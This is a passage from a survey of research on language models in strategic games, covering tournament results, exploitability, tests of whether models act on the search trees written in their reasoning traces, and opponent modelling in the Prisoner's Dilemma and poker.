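The order among the top four is uncertain, partly because gpt-6-astra, gemini-3.8-flash and claude-fable-5.1 were added later and played only three to five opponents each. The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips across all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight hardest. The weaker models lost most of their chips with weak hands, and the single mistake that lost them the most was calling a bet with a weak hand. The strong models made few such errors and differed from each other mainly in games with high temporal contingency.

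The ranking also held in other games, with a rank correlation of 0.96 on ten new betting games and 0.83 on ten card games without betting. Across six further games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, the pooled correlation was 0.95. Similarity to known poker games did not explain the results. Shadarevian and colleagues later found that 34 of the 50 rulebooks omitted or misstated details, but replaying matches with corrected rules moved no model by more than one place.

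### More thinking, known opponents and the content of traces

To test whether longer reasoning improved play, Shadarevian and colleagues ran four models at low and high effort, on the same deals and against the same opponents. The high-effort version did better each time:

| Model | Gain in chips per game | 95% interval | Pairs of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1-pro | +0.53 | +0.40 to +0.60 | 30 |
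| claude-sonnet-4.6 | +0.37 | −0.31 to +1.21 | 104 |
| gpt-5.4 | +0.19 | 0.00 to +0.36 | 94 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | +0.06 | −1.83 to +2.00 | 32 |

Only the gain for gemini-3.1-pro is statistically significant, and it comes from just three games. The test therefore suggests that thinking longer helps, but it cannot show whether the extra text amounted to a search.

Another experiment replaced the opposing model with a program that followed a fixed strategy. Three language models wrote these programs for 20 games. The player could read the opponent's full strategy in only some matches. Reading it gained the player an average of 0.72 chips per game.

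In five of these games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), gpt-5.4 scored 1.02 when it was told the program's strategy and 0.81 when it wasn't. Claude-sonnet-4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71. (Scores can exceed 1 through luck in the deals.) Llama-3.3-70b scored 0.53 either way. The two stronger models could therefore calculate an almost perfect response to a strategy they knew, which is an important part of game solving. Equilibrium play is harder, because the model must find a strategy that holds up against every possible opponent.

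Shadarevian and colleagues also had a language model score the reasoning behind 9,778 moves. It gave each trace from 0 to 3 points for reasoning about the opponent, about private information and about future play. An extra point for reasoning about private information was associated with 1.15 more chips in games where the player's own cards mattered most than in other games. An extra point for reasoning about future play was associated with 0.93 more chips in games with high temporal contingency than in other games. Reasoning about the opponent showed no similar benefit in games where the opponent mattered most.

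Four different judges produced the same pattern on a smaller sample. With an earlier set of game features, however, neither of the two positive effects was statistically significant. The results are also only correlations, and a trace may discuss the player's hand at length because that hand decides the game. The judge had access only to the reasoning in the model's response, and for closed models this may omit much of the original trace.

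In one three-card game, a public rule reveals who holds the queen, so an opponent who bets must hold the king or the jack. In their traces, both gpt-6-astra and gpt-5.4 work out an equilibrium in which the opponent always bets the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13. This makes calling and folding equally good for the player with the queen.

In this case, written reasoning produced a mixed strategy, but it didn't help gpt-6-astra in the tournament. The model bluffed against llama-3.3-70b, which always called, and lost six chips each time. Its rating for this game was −0.95. An equilibrium strategy would make up for such losses by winning more with the king, but against an opponent who always calls, a player who never bluffs earns more.

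### Play against the equilibrium

The closest test of the view that only the resulting play matters uses the 27 games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve, 26 exactly and one with negligible error. Ten models played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategies. The five frontier models lost an average of 0.004 chips per deal, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28. The three weakest models lost an average of 0.88. The frontier models' result is consistent with breaking even against opponents that no strategy can beat on average.

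The researchers also scored 66,306 tournament decisions from 24 of the solved games. They defined a decision's regret as the number of chips it gives up compared with the best action, assuming both sides play the rest of the deal at equilibrium. Frontier models chose an action with zero regret 98% of the time in the easiest third of the games and 93% in the hardest third, compared with 89% and 69% for the weakest models. gpt-6-astra did so 99.1% of the time overall and at least 98.6% of the time in every third. Only two of the 16 games in the hardest third were small enough to score.

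The models rarely randomized as the equilibrium strategy does, so these numbers do not mean that they played it. At information sets where the equilibrium mixes actions, the researchers gave each model the same prompt ten times. Gpt-6-astra changed its answer at only 9% of these sets. The strongest models nearly always chose the action that the equilibrium uses most, while the weaker models more often settled on a rarer one. Gpt-5.4 came closest to the correct proportions, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

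### Breaking even is not the same as being unexploitable

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, which plays rock, paper and scissors equally often. Each choice of rock also has zero regret against that strategy, since paper and scissors would do no better. The player therefore scores perfectly on both of GENSTRAT's tests, but is as exploitable as the rules allow, because an opponent who always plays paper wins every game.

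The same problem arises in the hidden version of the small game, where always choosing A and always choosing B are both exploitable but break even against the equilibrium opponent. Because an equilibrium opponent does not adapt, a player does worse against it by choosing inferior actions, but not by choosing good actions in the wrong proportions.

In GENSTRAT, every best action was part of the equilibrium strategy in only about 37,000 of the 66,306 decisions. In the rest, a model could choose an action that the equilibrium never uses and still get a perfect score of zero regret. An opponent might be able to exploit a model that did this regularly.

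Shadarevian and colleagues therefore made a separate calculation for the information sets where the equilibrium mixes. They used each model's own answers at those sets, kept all its other moves at equilibrium, and worked out how much a best-responding opponent could gain. On average, a top-tier model would lose about 0.06 chips per deal and one of the weakest models 0.13, while gpt-6-astra would lose only 0.02.

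For the player who always chooses rock, the same calculation gives a loss of 1 per game, the largest possible. The low figure for the top tier is therefore evidence that its failure to randomize does little to worsen its results in these games. One reason may be that an equilibrium often strongly favours one action, so always choosing that action departs from it only slightly.

The figure of 0.06 chips per deal is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the top tier's exploitability, which is what an opponent could win from a model's full strategy. The calculation replaces every other move with a perfect one, so it leaves out mistakes elsewhere, and these can reinforce each other. An opponent may have to give up some chips to reach a position that a model plays badly, and it might take two such positions to win those chips back. Mistakes can also cancel out, for example if a model bluffs too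 often with one hand and too rarely with another.

The regret scores do not fill this gap because they cover only positions that arose in matches between language models, and an opponent could steer play towards others. A full measurement would require recording the model's action probabilities at every information set, without replacing any of its moves, and then calculating a best response to all of them together.

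Even that would be possible only in small games. Most of the 23 unsolved games are too large to solve on a single machine, and full-size poker is far larger. In games of that size, matches can show which of two models is stronger but cannot put an upper limit on how much an untested opponent might win. A proof about how a model chooses its moves can cover untested positions, so that process matters most in the games where the model's play is hardest to check.

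## Whether moves depend on the trees that models write out

A proof about how a model chooses its moves applies only if the model actually uses the method in the proof. Reasoning traces about games often contain passages such as "if I play here, they block there, and then I win at the other end", which look like tree search. Chen and colleagues tested whether such passages affect the move the model then makes.

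### Four-in-a-row

They used a game on a board with four rows and nine columns. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. Van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021), who used the same game to study human planning, estimated that it has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. Both players can see the whole board, so minimax value backup is a sound way to choose a move.

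The tournament had 27 entrants, counting different effort settings of the same model separately, and 1,404 games, an average of four per pair. The 14 entrants with open traces, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, provided 9,696 traces. The other 13 included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Turning prose into a tree

GPT-5 read each trace and listed the moves considered in it as a tree. Depth 1 holds the model's own candidate moves, depth 2 the opponent's replies, depth 3 the model's answers to those, and so on. A square counts only if it appears in the trace as a possible move. Simple text matching would therefore overcount. A program that picked out every coordinate found 18.1 per trace, while a human reader found only 6.3 moves, because most of the other coordinates described pieces already on the board.

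To check the extraction, a person transcribed the trees in 140 traces by hand, ten from each entrant. Chen and colleagues compared the two versions with a measure from Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose *ReJump* also represents reasoning traces as trees:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other) / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

The average was 0.956. GPT-5 got the maximum depth right in 98.6% of traces and the entire tree right in 75%, and a typical mismatch involved a single node. Overlooking deep moves would have been the most damaging error, because it would make the models seem more short-sighted than they were. GPT-5 missed more moves at greater depths, but it also added more spurious ones, so the totals stayed close. At depth 3 and beyond, it counted 158 moves and the person counted 164.

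The hand-made trees contain 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies by the opponent, so more than three-quarters of the candidates have no written reply. A minimax search would consider at least one reply to every candidate that didn't end the game, and usually many more.

### Depth and breadth

The language models' average search depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies. An average of 1.00 means that the model never wrote down a reply to a move. Human players search about 4 to 6 plies ahead in this game, but researchers estimated that depth by fitting a search model to people's moves, whereas the depth for language models comes from what they wrote. Either measure may miss moves that the player considered.

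Chen and colleagues then used regression to predict each model's win rate from the breadth of its search (how many candidate moves it considered) and its depth. Only breadth predicted win rate, whereas among people, stronger players search deeper. The regression covers only 14 entrants, and it cannot show that breadth causes wins, since a better model might both notice more good moves and play better for other reasons.

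### Four formulas for choosing a move

A tree in the trace might have no influence on the move, so Chen and colleagues compared four formulas for predicting which move a model would choose. All of them start from a quick score for a position, h, which adds up weighted features such as pieces in the centre and partly completed lines. The researchers fitted the weights separately to each model's own moves. Each formula gives every candidate move a value and turns the values into probabilities:

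probability of a move = e^(its value) / sum of e^(value) over all candidates

The formulas differ in which moves are candidates and how they get their values:

- **No-tree:** every legal move is a candidate, and its value is h for the position right after it. The formula ignores the trace.
- **Myopic:** only the moves that the trace considers are candidates. Their values are still h for the position right after each move.
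- **Full-tree:** the candidates are the same, but their values come from minimax value backup, starting from h at the end of each written line.
- **Discount:** values pass up the tree as in the full-tree formula, but a factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of deeper positions. If γ is 0, the result is the same as the myopic formula.

Suppose a trace contains moves X, Y and Z, with two replies each to X and Y. A fourth legal move, W, is not in the trace, but h gives it +2.

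```
model to move
├── X   (quick score: +2)
│   ├── first reply    +1
│   └── second reply   +2
├── Y   (quick score: +3)
│   ├── first reply    +2
│   └── second reply   −2
└── Z   (quick score: 0, no reply written)
```

The myopic values of X, Y and Z are +2, +3 and 0, so the myopic formula predicts Y. In the full tree, the best reply to X lowers its value to +1 and the best reply to Y lowers its value to −2, while Z stays at 0, so the full-tree formula predicts X.

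| Move | No-tree | Myopic | Full-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 21% | – | – |
| X | 21% | 26% | 71% |
| Y | 56% | 71% | 4% |
| Z | 3% | 4% | 26% |

If the model plays Y, the myopic formula has made the best prediction. Chen and colleagues scored predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is −ln of the probability that a formula gave to the move actually played. Here it is 0.58 for the no-tree formula, 0.35 for the myopic one and 3.35 for the full-tree one. They call the increase from myopic to full-tree (here 3.00) "depth harm" and the decrease from no-tree to myopic (here 0.23) "candidate gain".

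### The myopic formula predicts best

Thirteen of the 14 models had enough usable turns for this comparison, and depth harm was positive for all 13. On turns where the myopic and full-tree formulas disagreed and one of them was right, the myopic formula was right 1,236 times and the full-tree formula 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. Depth harm tended to be larger for models that searched deeper. In earlier work on people, the tree-search formula consistently predicted moves better than the myopic one.

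Candidate gain was largest for models that considered few moves. If a model writes about only two or three squares, choosing those squares matters most, and that happens before any written comparison.

Two checks make it less likely that the method itself produced the result. First, the researchers used the real trees to generate artificial moves from each formula, then tested whether their fitting procedure could identify the formula behind them. It could for 12 of the 13 models, all but the one with the fewest turns. Second, they replaced the features in h, which came from research on people, with a general set that counted each side's pieces in every possible line of four. The myopic formula still beat the full-tree formula for every model.

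The second check weakened one part of the result. With the general features, γ was zero for ten models but 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Deeper positions may therefore have influenced these models' choices somewhat.

A "myopic" model can still respond to its opponent's threats. The quick score takes account of lines that the opponent has almost completed, so a formula that looks only one ply ahead can favour a move that blocks an immediate win. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats relative to their own won more games.

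Whether or not models use their trees, the full-tree formula also has the disadvantage of counting only the replies written in the trace. In the example, X and Y lose value because the trace includes replies to them, while Z keeps its quick score because the trace includes no reply to it. A model might write several replies to a move because the move is promising. The formula would then penalise the moves the model had studied most, even if the model had used its analysis sensibly. A test that changes the trace avoids this problem.

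### Deleting parts of a trace

Chen and colleagues ran such a test on three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of a trace with its role, the candidate move it belonged to and the depth of every move it mentioned. In a check on 150 paragraphs, it found 98% of the moves that a person had marked and gave 97% of those the same depth as the person had. The researchers then deleted selected paragraphs, gave the tested model the remaining text as its own reasoning and had it answer without further thinking.

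The researchers always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, because the model could otherwise have just repeated it. The table shows how often each of the three models then changed its move, depending on what else they deleted. As a control, they made the same deletions in the longest branch about a move the model had not chosen.

| Text missing from the trace | Chosen move's branch | Largest unchosen branch |
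|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, with paragraphs that mention only first moves restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, with paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies also restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed the move in 0.0% to 2.1% of turns.

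The first row shows that the trace affects the choice rather than just justifying a move the model would have made anyway, although in 40% to 68% of cases the model chose the same move without the branch that discussed it. The second row shows that most of the effect comes from the shallow paragraphs. With these restored but all the deeper discussion of the chosen move still missing, the models changed their moves only two to three percentage points more often than in the control.

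This is strong evidence that a model doesn't need to reread its deeper analysis when it makes its final choice, but weaker evidence that the deeper analysis never mattered. Suppose a trace works through a long line after Y and then concludes in a separate paragraph, "so Y wins by force". The researchers would have restored that paragraph along with the other shallow text because it mentions only a first move, yet it contains the result of the deeper search. In the earlier written minimax search, the sentence "so B is worth −1" also reports the result of deeper search, and a reader who had only such sentences could still choose the right move.

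The comparison of formulas partly answers this objection. If deep lines regularly shaped the verdicts, moves should fit the full-tree formula better than they do. A more direct test would be to change the end of a deep line from a win to a loss, let the model continue reasoning from there, and see whether its verdict and move change.

### Why a model might ignore its own look-ahead

Chen and colleagues suggest three explanations, all of which could be true. A transformer may have difficulty passing values up a tree whose parts are scattered over a long text. It may have learned to look for immediate threats instead of using minimax. Or giving little weight to deeper analysis may be the best policy available, because the model's representation of the board becomes less accurate with each imagined move. If a model updated the board correctly 90% of the time at each ply, its position after four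 plies would be right only about 66% of the time.

If the third explanation is right, myopia would be a sensible response to errors, and a model that tracked the board better might start to use its deeper lines. The second explanation would be harder to reconcile with a game-solving guarantee, because a rule about threats may fail when an opponent has prepared a trap several moves deep.

Extra reasoning may still improve play. GPT-OSS-120B won more often at high effort than at medium effort. The additional text could help by adding candidate moves or catching a missed threat, even if the model does not back up values from deep positions.

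The study also covers only one game and leaves out models with closed traces. All the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Shadarevian and colleagues included newer models in GENSTRAT, but the link they found between reasoning about future play and better results doesn't show that the models used the plans they wrote.

### Related tests in chess and tic-tac-toe

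Studies of other games also find gaps between what a model writes and what it plays, though none repeats Chen and colleagues' full analysis. In the closest comparison, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to play chess. Some versions first learned to name the best move in a position. Others learned to write the best line of play, four to six plies long, followed by how much it would improve the position. Both kinds then went through reinforcement learning.

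Models trained on single moves and models trained on lines of play reached similar strength, but those trained on single moves often chose a good move that did not match their reasoning. Those trained on lines of play mostly kept the two consistent. The link between reasoning and move therefore depends on training, and rewarding correct moves does not guarantee it. The measure is fairly weak, however, because another language model judged this agreement, and reasoning could agree with a move without having caused it.

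Dionisopoulos and colleagues also trained a version on alpha-beta search written out in ordinary English, with branches, values and pruning decisions, but this made the model worse. After similar training, a smaller model could predict 71% of the tokens in such text almost with certainty, because it had memorised the stock phrases around the moves and values. Much of the training therefore taught the model to imitate the wording of a search. Schultz and colleagues' model, by contrast, learned to use minimax from compact trees with few words, so the form of the examples may matter.

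In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach tic-tac-toe to three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In some of the resulting traces, the model described the board incorrectly and looked ahead from that description, yet chose an optimal move. The written look-ahead could have produced such a move only by luck. During training, the best model's internal activity came to reflect much more clearly how far the game had progressed, but it still reflected strategic facts, such as the need to block, only faintly. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the models chose the corresponding move only a little more than half the time. A search that considered every line of play would find the same values on both boards, though it might break ties differently.

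Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, examined explanations of moves in 200 chess endgame puzzles. In a test on 50 of the puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B tried to guess which move another model had chosen. It succeeded 4.7% of the time from the position alone, 7.3% when it also saw the explanation with the moves masked, and 68% when the moves were left in. The explanations named a move clearly but contained little else that pointed to it. They still had some influence on models' choices. In two of three prompt styles, a model was less likely to rank the correct move among its top three after seeing an explanation from an unrelated puzzle. These were mostly short explanations from models without long reasoning, so they are weaker evidence about reasoning traces than the deletion experiment.

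Examining a network's internal activity can give a different answer from reading its text. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network, not a language model, that looks ahead internally but has learned preferences that can override the look-ahead. A language model might similarly search without writing the search down, or search correctly and then fail to act on the result. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looked for planning in language models' internal activity and found mostly step-by-step reasoning with a short horizon.

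### Judging a game before playing it

A model could also use simulated play to estimate whether a new game is fair. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models and people to predict the outcomes of 121 games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe. The variants changed features such as the board size or which lines counted as a win. About 20 people judged each game, and each model gave 20 answers.

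When the researchers read DeepSeek-R1's traces, they found that the model explicitly simulated play for only some of the games. More often, it drew an analogy with a familiar game or tried to calculate the expected result directly. Analogy was a reasonable approach, because the researchers had asked both people and models about the game as a whole, not for a move. Even so, the traces show that a model can reason at length about a game without playing through it.

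Collins and colleagues could estimate the result under optimal play for 78 of the games. The table shows R², the share of variation in those results that each set of predictions accounted for.

| Source of the predictions | R² |
|---|---|
| Simulated games between random players | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.43 |
| o1 | 0.50 |
| People new to the games | 0.62 |
| o3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 |
| Simulated games using Monte Carlo tree search | 0.89 |

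DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are open, did little better than a program that simulated random moves. GPT-5 performed much closer to the tree-search program, and its predictions also resembled that program's. Collins and colleagues suggest that the stronger models might be simulating play, but no one can check because their traces are closed. DeepSeek-R1 rarely simulated play in its traces, but this doesn't establish that GPT-5 rarely does.

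Models did not use measurably more reasoning tokens on games that differed from tic-tac-toe in more ways. This is consistent with models not adjusting how much they reason to suit the game, though an unfamiliar rule doesn't always make a game harder to search.

### Making the tree easier to follow

If models don't use deep lines because the text obscures the tree's structure, clearer labels should help. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) tested this in *LinTree* on three kinds of puzzle: rearranging blocks, finding a path through a grid and pushing boxes onto targets in Sokoban. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on records of searches, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions that took fewer steps.

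One version of the records gave only each action and the state it led to. The other added a parent pointer, a number that identifies the earlier state from which the search continues:

```
without pointers:   move left -> (6,5)
with pointers:      from state 1, move left -> state 3: (6,5)
```

The two versions described the same searches. For comparison, the researchers trained the same language model to score one possible step at a time, while an ordinary program kept track of the tree and always tried the best-scoring step. Each cell below shows the share of puzzles solved, followed by the average number of search steps.

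| Puzzle | Written search, no pointers | Written search, with pointers | External search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 97.3%, 8.25 | 100%, 7.31 | 99.8%, 8.56 |
| Grid paths | 94.9%, 14.80 | 100%, 14.28 | 100%, 16.99 |
| Sokoban | 85.9%, 63.54 | 89.6%, 52.82 | 99.1%, 64.08 |

Without pointers, the model solved fewer puzzles than the external program, even though it had access to the whole history of its search. With pointers, it matched or slightly beat the program on the two easier puzzles and used fewer steps on all three. In Sokoban it still sometimes wrote impossible moves. When the researchers blocked these, as the external program's rules already did, the model's success rate rose to 98.9%.

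The failures are especially relevant to Chen and colleagues' result because a model can carry out a useful search in its own text and still fail to use what it found. In 94% of the grid-puzzle failures without pointers, the written search had reached the goal, but the model then gave a wrong path as its answer. In Sokoban, such cases made up 71% of the failures without pointers and 45% with them, so clearer structure reduces the problem.

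*TSLM* (2026) also marks branches with special tokens, and reports 100% accuracy on the 24 Game, compared with 17% for a model that writes its search as sequential text. Neither result covers games with an opponent, where a model would also have to compare the replies at each branching point. Pointers show where those replies are but don't compare them. Kang and colleagues tested only one small model, which they had trained to write searches in a fixed format, so it is still unknown whether pointers would make a general reasoning model act on the deeper lines it writes in prose.

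## Whether models reason about the opponent

A reasoning trace can contain many remarks about the opponent without making the model any harder to beat. Some remarks predict a single reply, such as "They will block at the other end." Minimax search produces such predictions without any information about who is playing. Other remarks describe a particular opponent, such as "This player folds too often." A model can learn this only from past play or from being told, and it can benefit from the description if it is right. Equilibrium search instead finds a strategy that limits the loss against every possible opponent. A model could be excellent at reading opponents and still have no such limit on its losses, because exploiting a weakness usually means moving away from equilibrium.

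### What a mistaken model costs

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors believes its opponent chooses rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, paper earns an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per game, so the best response is to play paper every time. But if the belief is wrong and the opponent always plays scissors, the player loses 1 per game. The equilibrium strategy, which plays each move at random a third of the time, would have earned 0 on average in both cases.

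*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) calls a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is at most ε below the guaranteed value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Safe exploitation means profiting from a belief about the opponent while staying within such a limit. The table compares four strategies for the example.

| Strategy | Rock, paper, scissors | Payoff if the belief is right | Worst case |
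|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Best response in one game out of four, otherwise equilibrium | 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| Best 0.25-safe strategy | 33%, 58%, 8% | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Best response | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.40 | −1 |

The best 0.25-safe strategy earns twice as much as the simple blend for the same risk. It shifts probability to paper only from scissors, which would lose to the rock the opponent is expected to play.

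McCracken and Bowling's algorithm also changes ε from game to game, raising it after gains and lowering it after losses. In rock-paper-scissors, this limits the total expected loss over 1,000 games to about 7.5 points against any opponent. When they added the algorithm to 24 tournament programs that model their opponents, 15 scored significantly higher and none scored significantly lower.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, combine safe exploitation with search during play. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, instead check each complete strategy before using it. Their program solves a version of the game in which the opponent must follow the program's model of the opponent with probability p and can otherwise play freely. Against one flawed opponent in Leduc Hold'em, the strategy for p = 0.5 gained 46% as much as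 the best response and was 6% as exploitable. The program then calculates a best response to its new strategy, which it uses only if the possible loss is within a set limit. This limit holds even if the model of the opponent is wrong, though the program may win less.

This check is practical only in small games because it requires knowing how exploitable the player's whole strategy is, which can't be determined from any description of the opponent.

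### Beliefs about five fixed opponents

The Columbia University study *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) followed a model's beliefs about its opponent through each reasoning trace. The model, the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

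The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. The fourth, tit-for-tat, cooperated first and then copied the model's previous move. The fifth, grim, cooperated until the model defected once, then defected from then on. The prompt included the last ten rounds and gave the chance of another round as 70%, but it did not name the game or the opponent's strategy.

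Defecting is always best against the three opponents that ignore the model's moves. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout earns 3 / 0.3 = 10 points on average, while defecting throughout earns 5 + 0.7 × 1 / 0.3, or about 7.3. Against the grim opponent, the model should cooperate if it has never defected, and defect otherwise.

The researchers cut each trace after every sentence and asked the model, in two multiple-choice questions, which of the five opponents it faced and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability of each answer. The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those after the full trace. The last column shows how far through the trace the model's belief about the opponent typically settled.

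| Opponent | Identified correctly | Probability of the best action | Belief settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% | 29% |
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% | 40% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% | 67% |
| Grim | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% | 82% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% | 88% |

The model typically settled on an action only 98% of the way through its reasoning. For every opponent, changes in the model's belief about the opponent predicted later changes in its choice of action better than the reverse. In one round against the opponent that always cooperated, the model became confident of this around the 34th sentence and switched to defecting about five sentences later. One would expect this order if the model used its belief to choose a move, but timing alone cannot prove that it did.

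Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat, the only opponent with which it should always cooperate. Some of its improvement against the other opponents may therefore come from defecting more often in general. Against the random opponent, the model usually chose the best action even though it identified the opponent only 26% of the time, little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

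In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended with the wrong opponent, it had the right one earlier in the trace. In one round, it was almost certain of tit-for-tat for more than 15 sentences, then reread an old defection in the history and abandoned the idea. The 94.6% figure may overstate how often the model had worked out the answer, because a belief that keeps changing among five options is likely to be right at some point.

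The history could also be ambiguous. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects. Mistaking one for the other loses points. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating again would lose one round but restore cooperation, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect.

In a second test, Tirapongprasert and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from the model's reasoning trace and measured how much its predictions for the later text changed. In most traces, the model reviewed the history, formed and checked a theory about the opponent, and then calculated payoffs. When the opponent was easy to recognise, the model spent about 31% of the trace identifying it. In ambiguous games that share halved, and the model spent more of the trace repeating the history and backtracking. The test showed that later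 text depended on particular earlier sentences, but the researchers did not test whether removing those sentences would change the final move.

The third test used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a model's internal activations make it more likely to produce. In one tit-for-tat round, "exploit" appeared in the lens's readout 605 tokens before it appeared in the trace. In about 74% of rounds, words about exploitation appeared in the readout but never in the trace. A trace may therefore omit ideas present in the model's activations. However, the researchers did not test whether suppressing these ideas would change how the model played. Words about punishment were most common against the random opponent, which never punishes anyone, so they do not necessarily reflect an accurate view of the opponent.

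The study tests one fairly small model against opponents whose strategies never change. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also not zero-sum. Always defecting guarantees at least 1 point per round against any opponent, but it scores much worse against tit-for-tat than cooperating does. The results therefore concern recognising and responding to an opponent, and cannot show whether a model can guard against all opponents.

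### From belief to action

A model may recognise its opponent without acting on what it has recognised. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple classifiers to read information about a game from the activations of three open-weight models. In four of five tasks, the classifiers were more accurate than the models' own stated answers. In repeated games with two actions, a best response to the classifier's estimate of the opponent's strategy would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The main prompt allowed only an action as the answer, so written reasoning might close some of this gap.

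Stronger reasoning models can exploit simple patterns in an opponent's play. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared four models with 411 people in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors. The opponents were 15 programs with predictable habits, such as playing the move that beats the other player's previous one. The frontier models won more often than people did, including against more complex opponents. The researchers also searched for short programs that would predict each player's choices. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed model of the opponent than the best one for people, although a program can predict choices well without working the way the player does.

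### Poker agents that keep notes

In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played Texas Hold'em against each other for up to 100 hands per session. Across 20 sessions, the researchers varied whether the players could keep notes between hands and whether they received advice on poker strategy. They then graded what the players wrote about each opponent:

- **Level 0:** nothing specific to the opponent.
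- **Level 1:** a frequency, such as "folds 30%".
- **Level 2:** a trait, such as "aggressive player".
- **Level 3:** a prediction that depends on the situation, such as what a check after an earlier bet means.
- **Level 4:** a plan based on the opponent's habits.
- **Level 5:** a view of what the opponent thinks about the player.

Players with notes reached levels 3 to 5, often within 20 hands, whether or not they had received strategy advice. Players who were not allowed to write notes stayed at level 0, but the grades were based on notes, so a zero is weak evidence of what those players inferred. The instructions also told at least some of the players to track their opponents, so the tracking was not entirely unprompted.

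The notes seem to have affected play. Players with notes and strategy advice followed a standard chart of starting hands 67% of the time, compared with 79% for players who had the advice but no notes. Players with notes also bluffed specifically because they expected an opponent to fold, which the researchers never found among players without notes. But the chart is a cautious rule of thumb, not an equilibrium strategy, so players who depart from it are not necessarily exploiting an opponent.

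The evidence that the notes were accurate is much weaker. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55.4% were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the rest of the table, which was not significantly better than chance. Stronger descriptions tended to be of opponents who differed more. All three players were the same model, so there may have been few real differences to find. Because every player in a session had the same access to notes, the study also couldn't show whether notes helped a player win.

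*Poker Arena* (2026) bases half of its opponent-reading score on whether a model plays differently against different opponents, and half on how specific the model's written reasoning is. Including behavior makes the score less reliant on text, but a model can change its play without playing better. The opponent-reasoning scores in GENSTRAT showed no clear benefit in the games where the opponent mattered most.

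### Levels of "I think that you think"

Level 5 in Lin and Hou's scale involves reasoning about the opponent's reasoning. Game theorists usually measure this with a different scale, called level-k. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players. A level-1 player plays the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player plays the best response to level-1 players, and so on.

In a well-known example, players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player chooses 33, a level-2 player chooses 22 and a level-3 player chooses 15. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0, the equilibrium. People most often stop at level 1 or 2.

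Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave this game to 28 models, and 21 of them chose lower numbers when told that they were playing against other AI models. Their median choice was 20 against people and 0 against AI models. A model that chooses 20 against people may therefore be able to reason further but expect people to stop reasoning early. Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness, but a model could produce it if it only believed that AI models choose lower numbers than people. The models could also be recalling the usual answers, because the game is famous.

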